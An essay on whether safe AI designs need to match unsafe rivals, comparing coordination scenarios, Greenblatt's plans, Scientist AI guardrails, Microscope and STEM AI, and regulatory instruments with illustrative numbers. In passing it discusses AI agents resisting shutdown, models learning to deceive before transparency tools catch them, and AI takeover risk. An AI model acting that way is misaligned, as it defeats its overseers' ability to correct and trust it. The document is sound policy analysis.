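If developers would rather not race, a rule would help them do what they already want. *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, by Gilman, describes a podcast on which Russell gave some evidence that they would rather not. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop. In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

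Gilman calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but that isn't quite what Amodei and Hassabis describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing even if the others stop, so only a penalty will make them keep an agreement. A player who would prefer to stop when the others do is in a stag hunt, where inspections might reassure the players enough without heavy penalties.

Other developers may see the race differently. Russell told NDTV that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with Amodei, and only a binding rule could stop a developer who would carry on while the others stopped. A public promise to stop if everyone else does also commits a company to little, because the company can be fairly confident that it will never have to stop.

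David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a more cynical view in Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. He points out that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and he sees their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition. But Amodei and Hassabis didn't offer to slow down alone, and a company that did would be exposed to the loss that the competitiveness test is about. Amodei argues that to slow down together, the companies would need at least a waiver from competition law, because the authorities might otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion. If he is right, existing rules help keep the race going.

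Governments can stop a product. Gilman recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release, because the model had shown alarming abilities in cyberattacks during testing. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. A temporary order against one company falls far short of a standard that binds every developer, but it is some evidence that governments can affect the race.

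### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, calls for coordination and also offers a design of his own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that the answer to a question is true. An agent, by contrast, observes its surroundings and acts to achieve goals, so a badly chosen goal can lead it to resist being switched off.

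A Scientist AI gives up autonomy, which the market currently rewards most. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries makes AI more capable but also selects for more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous, systems. They don't claim that a Scientist AI would beat agents in such a race. They think global coordination is the only solution, and they hope countries will find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of the expected benefits of AI safely.

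Christiano also argued that agreement is easier when safety requires little sacrifice, but he wanted a design that comes close to matching the best unsafe system. For Bengio and colleagues, a safe system has to offer enough that countries would choose an agreement and the safe system over a race. A Scientist AI that delivered new medicines but couldn't run a company might meet that standard while losing badly in an open market.

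A Scientist AI has three proposed uses, and each requires a different degree of competitiveness. As a tool for scientists, it competes with agents that do research themselves. As an aid to building smarter AI safely, it doesn't need customers. Its third use is as a guardrail for agents, in case society builds them despite the risks. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is too high. When the estimate is uncertain, the guardrail applies a stricter limit.

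A guardrail can leave the agent in place, so the customer keeps most of what the agent can do. The checks use computing power, and a cautious guardrail blocks some harmless actions by mistake. These drawbacks are an ordinary alignment tax, which a company might accept without a treaty if it were small.

Rules would matter even if a Scientist AI turned out to be fully competitive. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back the result and asking again. They want technical safeguards, security measures and regulation to prevent this. In an unconstrained race, users would have a reason to remove the feature that makes the design safe, so matching rivals on performance wouldn't be enough to keep it safe.

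### Judging Microscope AI and STEM AI again

Two of the 11 designs in Hubinger's paper also give up a lot for safety, and he has doubts about whether either is competitive. They are a good test of what a rule would change.

In Microscope AI, developers train a model to predict data. They use transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a model, to check that it is only predicting and isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned, and people use that knowledge to make decisions.

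Hubinger expects that developers could train powerful predictors competitively, but he doesn't know how expensive it would be to extract what the predictors had learned. He says performance may be the biggest uncertainty. Microscope AI wouldn't provide fine motor control or make the many small decisions for which hiring a person is too expensive. It might do well in jobs that involve a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher, where keeping a person involved costs relatively little. Some customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who could be easier to negotiate with.

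Developers train STEM AI only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't modeling anything else. Since it has no detailed model of people, it should be much less able to trick them.

STEM AI's training competitiveness depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, which Hubinger left open in 2020. Its narrow range of uses could be a massive limitation, but he thought advances in areas like protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything else advanced AI could provide. His more distinctive objection is that STEM AI can't help align later systems, because it is safe only as long as it doesn't think about humans. It could therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making that AI more likely to be aligned.

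Now suppose a rule bans the less safe alternative and every developer obeys it. For Microscope AI, that alternative is a general-purpose agent, and for STEM AI it is any general AI that models people.

The objections about losing a lead mostly disappear, because no rival can release an agent during the year a developer might spend extracting knowledge from a predictor. The gaps in what the systems can do remain, although they matter less. A customer who wants thousands of small decisions made automatically still can't get them from Microscope AI, but now hires people or goes without instead of buying an agent from a less careful developer.

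The rule doesn't help with the technical objections. If transparency tools can't extract useful knowledge from a predictor, there is no product, even without competitors. Hubinger also questions whether there is a clear difference between predicting and pursuing a goal. A model that can identify the best action for some agent probably had to search for it, and the model might learn to deceive people before the tools detect the search. STEM AI has a similar problem, since a model limited to permitted subjects might create another model that isn't.

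A ban would make these problems more urgent. An inspector would need the same distinction and the same tools as the developer to tell a legal predictor from an illegal agent. If the tools aren't good enough to show that Microscope AI is safe, they probably aren't good enough to enforce a rule that allows it and forbids agents.

A ban weakens the objection that STEM AI can't help with alignment, because people have more time to do the alignment research themselves. But the objection becomes stronger if STEM AI leads to much cheaper computer chips, for example, because the banned systems become easier to build and the ban harder to enforce. Hubinger suggests steering STEM AI toward technologies that might assist alignment, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but he is unsure whether this would work.

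A ban could therefore change which of the two designs is better. In an open race, the argument for STEM AI is strong, because its discoveries might give a careful developer a decisive advantage. Under a ban, that advantage is less necessary and the side effects matter more. Microscope AI then looks better, because it might give people the knowledge to build other systems safely.

### A wrong test or a threshold that moves

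Competitiveness still matters even if rules can change the race. Hubinger's training test already accounts for the developer's lead, so a rule that holds rivals back changes the result under the same test. The critics are then right only that the required level of competitiveness should vary.

His performance test, by contrast, depends on the jobs people want done and not on rivals. A ban on agents doesn't change what people want, so Microscope AI gets the same result. In an unconstrained race, an unsafe system does the jobs that the safe one can't, but under an effective ban, those jobs go undone or people do them, which is expensive rather than catastrophic. The critics are therefore right that a poor result shouldn't automatically rule out a design, even though the result is correct.

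Russell's position goes beyond moving the threshold, and it is convincing as advice to a regulator deciding whether to approve a system. An aviation authority doesn't approve a dangerous aircraft because its manufacturer is losing to a competitor. But the legislature that creates the regulator needs to know whether any useful design could pass, because if none can, the standard amounts to a ban on the technology. The design has to be useful as well as safe, since Christiano's spreadsheet would easily meet Russell's standard but wouldn't help anyone waiting for a cure.

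Even under a perfectly enforced rule, a safe design has to be worth more to its developer than building nothing, and worth enough to the public that voters and governments keep supporting the rule. This is a much lower standard than matching the best unsafe system. Researchers can help governments meet it by working on designs that would lose an open race, because a legislature can't require a slower and safer method that nobody has developed.

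### Designs that depend on an agreement

People who want to keep the test fixed reply that a design that works only under an agreement will fail if the agreement does. A September 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times concluded that making AI safer was technically feasible but that agreeing to do it might not be, because American companies were at odds with their own government and America was at odds with China. InternetUA reports that President Trump called fears of human extinction fake and said that legal limits would help China win.

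Russell answers that an agreement would serve everyone's interests. He told NDTV that countries banned CFCs, the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer, because the damage threatened all of them. An AI system that escapes control is likewise a danger to every country, including the one that built it.

This works only if governments believe in the danger. A government that expects an unsafe system to escape control has little reason to build one secretly, so it would mostly comply even with weak enforcement. A government that considers the danger a hoax sees the same system as a way to get ahead. Each government also has to guess which view the others hold. The CFC ban is therefore better evidence that countries can act once they agree on a danger than that they will agree on one.

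A rule can also fail if it doesn't cover a competitor or can't reach one. Russell himself thinks that nobody can stop software from spreading. In *TI pioneer*, an interview for Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, he warns that people can remove the safeguards from AI models that are free to download, and says the only solution is to build a permanent safety lock into chips when they are made. That would require the cooperation of chipmakers and the governments that oversee them, which is much more than a license to release a product requires.

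The longer a design needs the agreement to last, the more risk it inherits. Suppose an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 90% chance of lasting two years but only a 60% chance of lasting ten. A design that needs protection only until researchers finish something better is therefore much less risky than one that needs it for as long as anyone wants an agent.

The designs also have different lasting effects if the agreement collapses. When competitors return, Microscope AI loses customers to agents but doesn't become dangerous, and people keep whatever they have learned from it, including anything that helps them build those agents safely. A guardrail can keep checking agents if their owners are willing to pay for it. STEM AI could leave the world worse prepared, with better technology for building advanced AI and no better understanding of how to align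 it.

Designs that need no agreement depend instead on a large lead or a method that makes AI safe without making it any less capable.

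## The case for judging each design under several levels of coordination

Nobody knows whether there will be an agreement, a large lead or a way of making AI safe that takes few extra resources. A third view is that researchers should therefore judge each design under several conditions instead of assuming one of these outcomes. On this view, they should ask how well it would work with a treaty, with a government that controls only its own companies, and with no help from anyone, and expect the answers to differ.

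In *Planning for extreme AI risks*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research complains that existing plans tend either to describe what the world would do if everyone acted competently, or to be so practical that they dismiss measures that might be essential, such as international governance.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will, or how much governments and companies are prepared to do about misaligned AI. Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. Despite the title, there are five plans:

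| Plan | Who cooperates | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work, behind a lead that the government secures |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Alignment work, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI |
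| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in C | Getting safety research out of AI with limited computing power, and preparing for a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Trying to build political will |

A handoff here means letting AI systems take over the work of developing and aligning their successors.

Greenblatt's plans replace Hubinger's single "reasonable lead" with several. Plans A and B leave time for a method that adds three months, as does Plan C if the company is more than three months ahead. Plan A also leaves time for a method that adds 18 months. Plan B might, if the government secures more than the minimum lead, but Plan C does not. Yudkowsky guesses that doing a four-year project carefully would take at least two extra years, which only Plan A clearly allows.

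In Plan D, the safety team is limited by computing power as well as time. The company keeps developing AI without waiting for the team, so the team can use only methods that fit its small computing budget. It might manage a slow method that runs on a few chips, but not a fast one that needs half the company's data centers.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Both figures are his judgement, as are the probabilities he gives to the plans. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. But that contest was about events that people could check afterward, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers.

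The gap between the 7% risk under Plan A and the 75% risk under Plan E matters more than either figure. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening. A perfect design for that world would remove all of its remaining risk, lowering the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower it by almost as much, 0.68 points. On these figures, a world that coordinates so well has little risk left for a better design to remove, and the larger gain comes from making that coordination more likely.

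However, the 7% is presumably based on the assumption that researchers would use the ten years well, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if governments agreed to wait but nobody had a slow, safe design worth waiting for.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the leaders and staff of AI companies especially important. This is plausible because the risk is already fairly low under Plan A, and nobody would use the research under Plan E. Under Plans C and D, a method might be used if it takes two months but not if it takes six.

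Greenblatt's advice leads to much the same research as Christiano's strict standard, since both favor methods that are quick and cheap. But unlike that standard, his advice would change with politics, because it depends on how likely each plan is. If the US government began to take control of the leading projects, Plan B would become more likely and a method that takes 18 months would be worth more.

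### Scenarios that differ in more than time

In Greenblatt's plans, danger rises as cooperation falls. The four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) don't follow such a simple order. Barnett and Scher write for the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Hubinger wrote his comparison of designs.

- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, then use them, possibly for decades.
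- **US National Project:** The US government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI development everywhere else.
- **Light-Touch:** Private companies carry on with little government intervention, much as they do today.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** Countries keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

They rate each scenario on four kinds of catastrophe. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

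| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Alignment research mainly reduces the risk of losing control of AI. If a US National Project had a perfectly aligned system, its high risk of losing control would fall, but the risk of war would remain. The risk of lock-in might even grow, because a government with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could more easily impose its will on everyone else. A design can therefore greatly reduce the main danger in one scenario and do nothing about the others.

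Threat of Sabotage also separates cooperation and time, which Greenblatt's plans combine. AI progress is slow in this scenario even though nobody has agreed to slow down, so a developer might have time for a method that would be too slow for an open race. But the developer could lose that time, because the threats work only while countries can see into each other's projects and stop them quickly. Barnett and Scher suspect that countries might need a lot of coordination to keep those abilities.

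The ratings come mostly from the scenario descriptions, not from data. They also reflect a belief that losing control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks alignment is only moderately hard would lower the "high" rating for Light-Touch and might then prefer it to a Halt that delays the benefits of AI for decades.

Barnett and Scher favor the Halt and call the other three scenarios reckless. But they accept that there isn't enough political will for a Halt now, so they ask governments to build the ability to stop before deciding whether to use it. Their list of about 400 research questions also covers the scenarios they oppose, including how to make a US National Project somewhat less dangerous. They expect reality to be a mixture of the four.

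Even the Halt's proponents call it "not a complete strategy", because people would still have to find a safe way to build advanced AI before the Halt ended. Researchers could choose a slow method during those years, but it would still have to work.

### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

The nonprofit AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends one level of coordination, but its technical supplement plans for a lower one. The report's Plan A is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement, an alignment roadmap, is for a company operating without such a deal. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the authors says they wrote the roadmap from the perspective of Plan C, with much less lead time.

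The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that rivals, American or foreign, will overtake it within one to 12 months if it stops. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. They still lean toward continuing, and would accept a large chance of an AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

The same roadmap could apply if the US government regulated AI companies as strictly as possible without losing to China. A national law could therefore end the race between American companies but still leave developers with only a few months to make AI safe.

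The outcome depends on the alignment tax. If the tax is low, the company can give its method to its competitors, who will use it, and the world ends up with many aligned systems. If the tax stays high, competitors who are racing hard will refuse the method and will probably end up with AI that nobody controls. The company must then outrace them, get governments to stop them or make them use the high-tax method, or sabotage them. Outracing them is harder if the company uses the high-tax method itself.

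In Plan C, a design therefore has to be competitive in two ways. Suppose a method takes four months to get right and then doubles the cost of running the system. A company with a six-month lead can finish it in time, so the method passes Hubinger's training test. But rivals won't copy a method that doubles their costs. Unless the company can hold them off alone, it will need the coordination that Plan C was supposed to do without.

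### What a second design adds

A simple calculation shows how much it helps to have designs for more than one level of coordination. Design X gives a good outcome with probability 0.6, and developers can use it with or without coordination. Design Y gives a good outcome with probability 0.9, but developers will use it only under coordination, which has probability *c*. Without a usable design, the probability of a good outcome is 0.3.

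| Designs available | With coordination | Without coordination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| X only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6*c* |
| X and Y | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.3*c* |

If X already exists, adding Y raises the overall chance of success by 0.3*c*, because Y helps only when there is coordination, and then raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.9. If Y already exists, adding X raises the overall chance by 0.3(1 − *c*), because X helps only when there is no coordination. The two gains are equal at *c* = 0.5.

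At *c* = 0.1, X adds 27 percentage points to the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and Y adds three. X is nine times as valuable, so someone who can fund only one project should choose X unless Y is about nine times easier to develop. But Y still has some value, which a test that assumes no coordination would miss, just as a test that assumes coordination would miss the value of X.

The break-even point falls as the competitive design, X, gets worse. Let *x* and *y* be the chances of success with X and Y, and *b* the chance with neither. Y then adds *c*(*y* − *x*) to the chance of success, and X adds (1 − *c*)(*x* − *b*). The two are equal when *c* = (*x* − *b*)/(*y* − *b*).

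This explains how people who agree that coordination is unlikely can give opposite advice. Greenblatt says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" and recommends working on C and D. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also sees little political will, but wants most effort to go into preparing for the unlikely case in which a lot of it suddenly appears. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading companies carry on roughly as they have. If X can't improve on the remaining 2% chance of success, it adds nothing, while Y would add almost nine percentage points at *c* = 0.1. The disagreement is about *x*, the value of the best design a racing company would use, and better political forecasts wouldn't settle it.

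### Partial coordination

The calculation treats coordination as all or nothing, which is too simple. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) concludes that global coordination with uniform standards and binding enforcement is unrealistic under current conditions, but that partial coordination is still useful. Agreements between two countries or among a few laboratories, for example, make the participants less uncertain about how the others will respond.

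Suppose there is a 60% chance of no coordination, a 30% chance of partial coordination and a 10% chance of full coordination. Y needs full coordination, so it still adds 0.03 to the overall probability of success in a world that has X. A third design, Z, has only a 0.75 probability of success but also works under partial coordination. It improves on X by 0.15 in 40% of cases, so it adds 0.06. Z is less safe than Y but adds twice as much because it is usable four times as often. Researchers who consider only a free race and a perfect treaty could easily overlook a design like Z.

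Political plans can have the same advantage. Greenblatt likes Plan A partly because it's "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". Others aren't convinced that it's flexible enough. Among the reactions Mowshowitz collected, Marius Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but he came to see it as a good plan for a hard problem. Tyler John had the same reaction and still wanted "more nimble plans".

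Governments may also want to coordinate and still fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the great powers badly want to coordinate, but warns that this isn't enough, because a country might break its promises and develop unsafe AI anyway. If there is a 20% chance that governments want an agreement and a 50% chance that they could then make it work, *c* is 10%. Someone who judges designs by political will alone would overrate Y by a factor of two.

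The chance of coordination, *c*, also depends on the designs. If the option of requiring Y raised *c* from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.63 to 0.66, and Y would add 0.06 instead of 0.03. X could lower *c*, since governments that think X is good enough have less reason to negotiate.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Every number in the example is invented, and real estimates aren't much better. Researchers on decision-making call this deep uncertainty. In *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*, Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) use the term for cases in which nobody can know the probabilities with confidence. They warn that using the wrong probabilities leads to failure, and recommend testing each decision in several plausible futures to find one that holds up across them. *The Reasoning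 Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes methods of this kind as seeking robust options rather than a clear optimum.

This supports judging designs under several levels of coordination, because that is possible without knowing how likely each level is. Judging them this way doesn't always settle which design to choose. If developers can have only one, X is better in the worst case, with a 0.6 chance of success against 0.3 for Y. But the two tie on regret, which is how far a design falls short of the better one in a given world, because X falls short by 0.3 with coordination and Y by 0.3 without it.

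If developers have one design suited to weak coordination and another suited to strong coordination, they will have a suitable one whichever way coordination turns out. This is a good reason to develop both, although someone has to fund the work.

### Limited effort and limited time

Research effort is limited, and a portfolio can divide it among too many designs. If neither design exists, developing X adds 0.3 and developing Y adds 0.6*c*, which is only 0.06 at *c* = 0.1. At that value, a field with enough people for only one serious project should develop X.

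A larger field has more reason to divide its effort, because each additional team on the same design usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose ten teams already work on X, and an eleventh would raise the chance of finding it by two percentage points, while a first team on Y would raise the chance of finding Y by 20 points. At *c* = 0.1, either new team would add roughly 0.6 percentage points to the overall chance of success, even though X is much more valuable than Y. Low odds of coordination are therefore a reason to put fewer people on designs that need it, but not to abandon those designs.

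A more serious objection is that the example assumes developers find out whether there is coordination before they pick a design. If they have to commit before they know, at *c* = 0.1 they will pick X and succeed with probability 0.6, whether or not they also have Y. The extra three points come entirely from being able to switch, so they disappear.

Developers could have very little time to switch designs. In the scenario that Mowshowitz summarizes, candidates in the 2028 US presidential election compete with bold plans for AI, and the country adopts one in 2029. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. Developers would have about a year to change designs after learning which plan had been adopted. In that time they could switch to a design researchers had already tested, but probably not to one that had only been proposed.

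Researchers would therefore have to start on Y years before anyone knew whether it would be usable. They can reduce the risk of wasting that work by focusing on what several designs need. For example, the transparency tools that Microscope AI needs could also help a company in Plan C check a system before a handoff.

### Plans with more than one way to succeed

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens argues more broadly for covering several possibilities. He calls most plans depth-first because they are a series of steps that each depend on some condition, so the plan fails if any one condition doesn't hold.

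His example is Google DeepMind's safety plan (2025), which he considered the best from any leading AI company when he first drafted the essay. He lists eight conditions it needs. For instance, AI must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities when they exist, and AI that is useful enough to solve alignment must not be an existential threat. Google must also spend enough of its computing power on alignment research rather than on something more profitable, which is harder when rivals are close behind.

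If each of eight independent conditions has a 90% chance of holding, all of them hold only 43% of the time. At 95% each, the figure is 66%. The conditions probably aren't independent, which can help a depth-first plan. For example, developers have more time to find solutions if there are no sudden jumps, so those two conditions tend to hold together.

Dickens prefers a plan with three actions that each depend on a different condition, so that the plan works even if two of the conditions fail. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding and they are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one holds. Correlation between the conditions reduces this advantage, and if they always held or failed together, three actions would be no better than one.

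Microscope AI and STEM AI need different levels of coordination, but both fail without working transparency tools, with or without a treaty. Developers who want real protection from a portfolio of designs therefore need the designs to differ in their technical assumptions as well as their political ones.

Google's plan already has some technical breadth. Google aims to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goals, and to add safeguards meant to limit the harm if it does so anyway. Dickens would like more breadth at every level, but thinks it matters most at the start, where the main possibilities divide. He regards Barnett and Scher's report as the broadest published plan because it covers how each of the four scenarios might end well.

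Dickens reads the report as showing that Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions, and he suggests concentrating on the paths that need the fewest. The number of conditions is a weak guide, because one very unlikely condition can be worse than many likely ones. A plan that needs only a global agreement with a 10% chance is less likely to work than one that needs eight independent conditions with a 90% chance each. Dickens concedes in a footnote that the probability of all a plan's conditions holding together is what really matters.

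He wants AI companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and governments to require plans that cover a list of possible futures, such as fast and slow AI progress. Levels of coordination would fit naturally on that list. A company would have to say which safety methods it would use if its rivals had to use them too, and which if they didn't. Company policies already do this to a small extent when they depend on what rivals do. Writing such a plan takes little work, but having the fallback methods ready takes much more.

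Preparing for one future can also make another less likely. A commenter on Dickens's essay favors measures that don't interfere with other strategies, such as writing stories about well-behaved AI for models to learn from. Work on a slow, safe design also interferes little, since it takes researchers away from faster designs but doesn't threaten anyone. Plan B in *AI 2040*, by contrast, involves sabotaging foreign AI projects to gain time. A government that visibly prepared for it would give China a reason to race and to distrust any offer of a deal, which would make Plan A harder to reach.

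## How rules change how competitive a safe design has to be

Rules can help a slow or expensive design by giving a careful developer more time before a careless one catches up, or by making the careless developer's product less profitable. The simple, illustrative model below separates these effects, following Hubinger's division between training and performance. Its numbers are invented.

### Training: the lead over the nearest unbound rival

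The training test compares the delay a safe method adds with the developer's lead. If a rule makes competitors use the same method, they lose the same time, so the developer only has to stay ahead of the closest competitor that the rule doesn't cover or can't reach.

Suppose a safe method adds nine months. The nearest domestic rival is three months behind and the nearest foreign one is eight.

| Rules in force | Nearest unbound rival | Lead (months) | Left after the delay (months) |
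|---|---|---|---|
| None | Domestic | 3 | −6 |
| Export controls and security only | Domestic | 3 | −6 |
| Domestic rule only | Foreign | 8 | −1 |
| Domestic rule, export controls and security | Foreign | 12 | 3 |
| Treaty | A developer outside the treaty | 30 | 21 |

Export controls limit a rival country's access to advanced chips, and security stops rivals from stealing or copying a developer's models. In this example, the two together add four months to the developer's lead over the foreign rival, but without the domestic rule they achieve nothing, because the domestic rival is still only three months behind. The domestic rule alone falls a month short. Someone who assessed the domestic rule and the foreign measures separately would therefore reject both, even though the combination works.

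Research could close the same gap. If engineers cut the delay from nine months to seven, the method would pass under the domestic rule alone, with a month to spare.

### Performance: the expected penalty

Now suppose the less safe product would earn 100 and the safe one 70. Choosing the safe product means giving up 30, so the expected penalty for choosing the less safe one must exceed 30 to make the safe choice more profitable. The actual penalty must then exceed 60 if the authorities catch half of all violations, or 300 if they catch one in ten.

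The expected penalty also lowers the amount the safe product must earn to be worth choosing, from 100 with no penalty to 80 with an expected penalty of 20.

The power to stop a product can deter developers more than a fine can. If a developer caught selling the less safe product loses all 100 it would have earned, a 50% chance of being caught leaves it expecting 50, which is less than the 70 the safe product earns. The threat works without a fine as long as the authorities catch more than 30% of violations, but they have to act quickly. If they stop the product only after it has earned half its money, the expected loss at a 50% chance of being caught is only 25, and they also need a fine of more than 10.

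A fine also can't exceed what a company can pay. If the most it can pay is 40, the authorities would have to catch more than three quarters of violations.

All of this assumes the developer is comparing ordinary profits. A company that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner control of the world economy won't be deterred by a fine of 60, or probably by any fine. An authority would have to stop that company's training run.

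### What each instrument changes

| Instrument | What it changes in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mandate | Which rivals are unbound | Foreign developers may be out of reach |
| Licensing | Which rivals are unbound, and the chance of catching a violation before release | Waiting for approval adds to the delay |
| Liability | What the less safe product is expected to earn | Companies can't pay for the worst disasters |
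| Export controls and security | How far behind foreign rivals are | No effect on domestic rivals |
| Subsidies | What the safe product earns or costs | Some of the money may pay for capability |
| Shared safety research | The delay and the loss of performance | A cheaper method may not exist |

Which rivals a mandate covers depends on what it regulates. A country can apply product rules to everything sold there, including foreign products, but it can apply training rules only to developers within its jurisdiction. A foreign company might therefore have to meet the safety standard to sell in that country while remaining free to train whatever it likes at home. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to control even with product rules.

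Licensing makes violations easier to catch because nobody can openly sell an unlicensed product. But in the example with a domestic rule and export controls, the developer's lead is only three months after its delay. A two-month approval process would reduce that lead to one month, and a four-month process would put the developer behind. A slow regulator could undo what the export controls achieved, unless it let developers start the process while they were still working on safety.

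Liability works without inspectors, because a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. If the less safe product has a 5% chance of causing damage worth 1,000, the developer expects to pay 50 and will choose the safe product. But a developer with only 400 to lose expects to pay 20 and will take the risk. Liability is therefore weakest for catastrophes, where the damage exceeds a developer's assets by the most. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer could cover such losses.

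Governments can also use the tax system. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes research credits for safety work, credits for consumers who buy safe AI, penalties for companies that don't comply, and redistribution of the penalty money to companies that do. In the model, a consumer credit worth 15 raises the safe product's earnings to 85 and cuts the necessary penalty from 60 to 30. Redistribution is less dependable because it makes complying more attractive only when rivals cheat. Once everyone complies, there are no fines to share, and the penalty has to exceed 60 again.

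It also isn't always best for a government to give the more careful developer cheaper inputs, such as computing power. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a model in which competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how competitive each developer is. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* reports that if a government can tax or subsidize only one developer, the best choice in that model leaves the careful one paying relatively more. This is because developers respond differently to a price change, and the best choice depends on how much each changes its safety spending compared with its performance spending.

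That result applies to general inputs, which a developer can use for either purpose. It isn't evidence against paying for safety work directly, as Arbel's research credits would, but companies would then have an incentive to relabel ordinary product development as safety work.

Shared safety research is the only one of these instruments that might change what a rival does when the rules don't bind it. A foreign developer can ignore another country's mandate, but it may adopt a free method that adds only a week to development. In Christiano's terms, which the EA Forum entry uses, research reduces the alignment tax, while mandates, penalties and subsidies are ways of getting someone to pay it. Export controls do neither, but they give the leader more time for safety work before anyone overtakes it. Sharing a safety method is risky when it also makes models more capable, as InstructGPT's training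 did, because the rival gets that benefit too.

### How large the gaps are

The three-month domestic lead in the example is generous. A model typically stays in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, and The Decoder reports that the second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Several organizations have estimated the gaps that would matter under a domestic rule. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers, and lists its newer findings in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same comparison for cyberattack skills, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes its figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares Chinese models with American ones.

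| Estimate | What it compares | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models, five fields | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026, in Import AI | Open and closed models, narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, assembling furniture from photos | About 7 |
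| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 |

A nine-month delay is longer than every gap in the table. If the nearest rival not covered by a domestic rule is four months behind, a developer that takes on this delay would end up five months behind that rival. A three-month delay would fit within almost all of the estimated gaps.

The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap are separate measures, although many leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's later cyber estimate is near the top of AISI's new range, and the two use different tests.

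The choice of test can matter more than the date. According to DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like a model released eight months earlier. A safe method that added a five-month delay would be competitive by the second estimate but not the first. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

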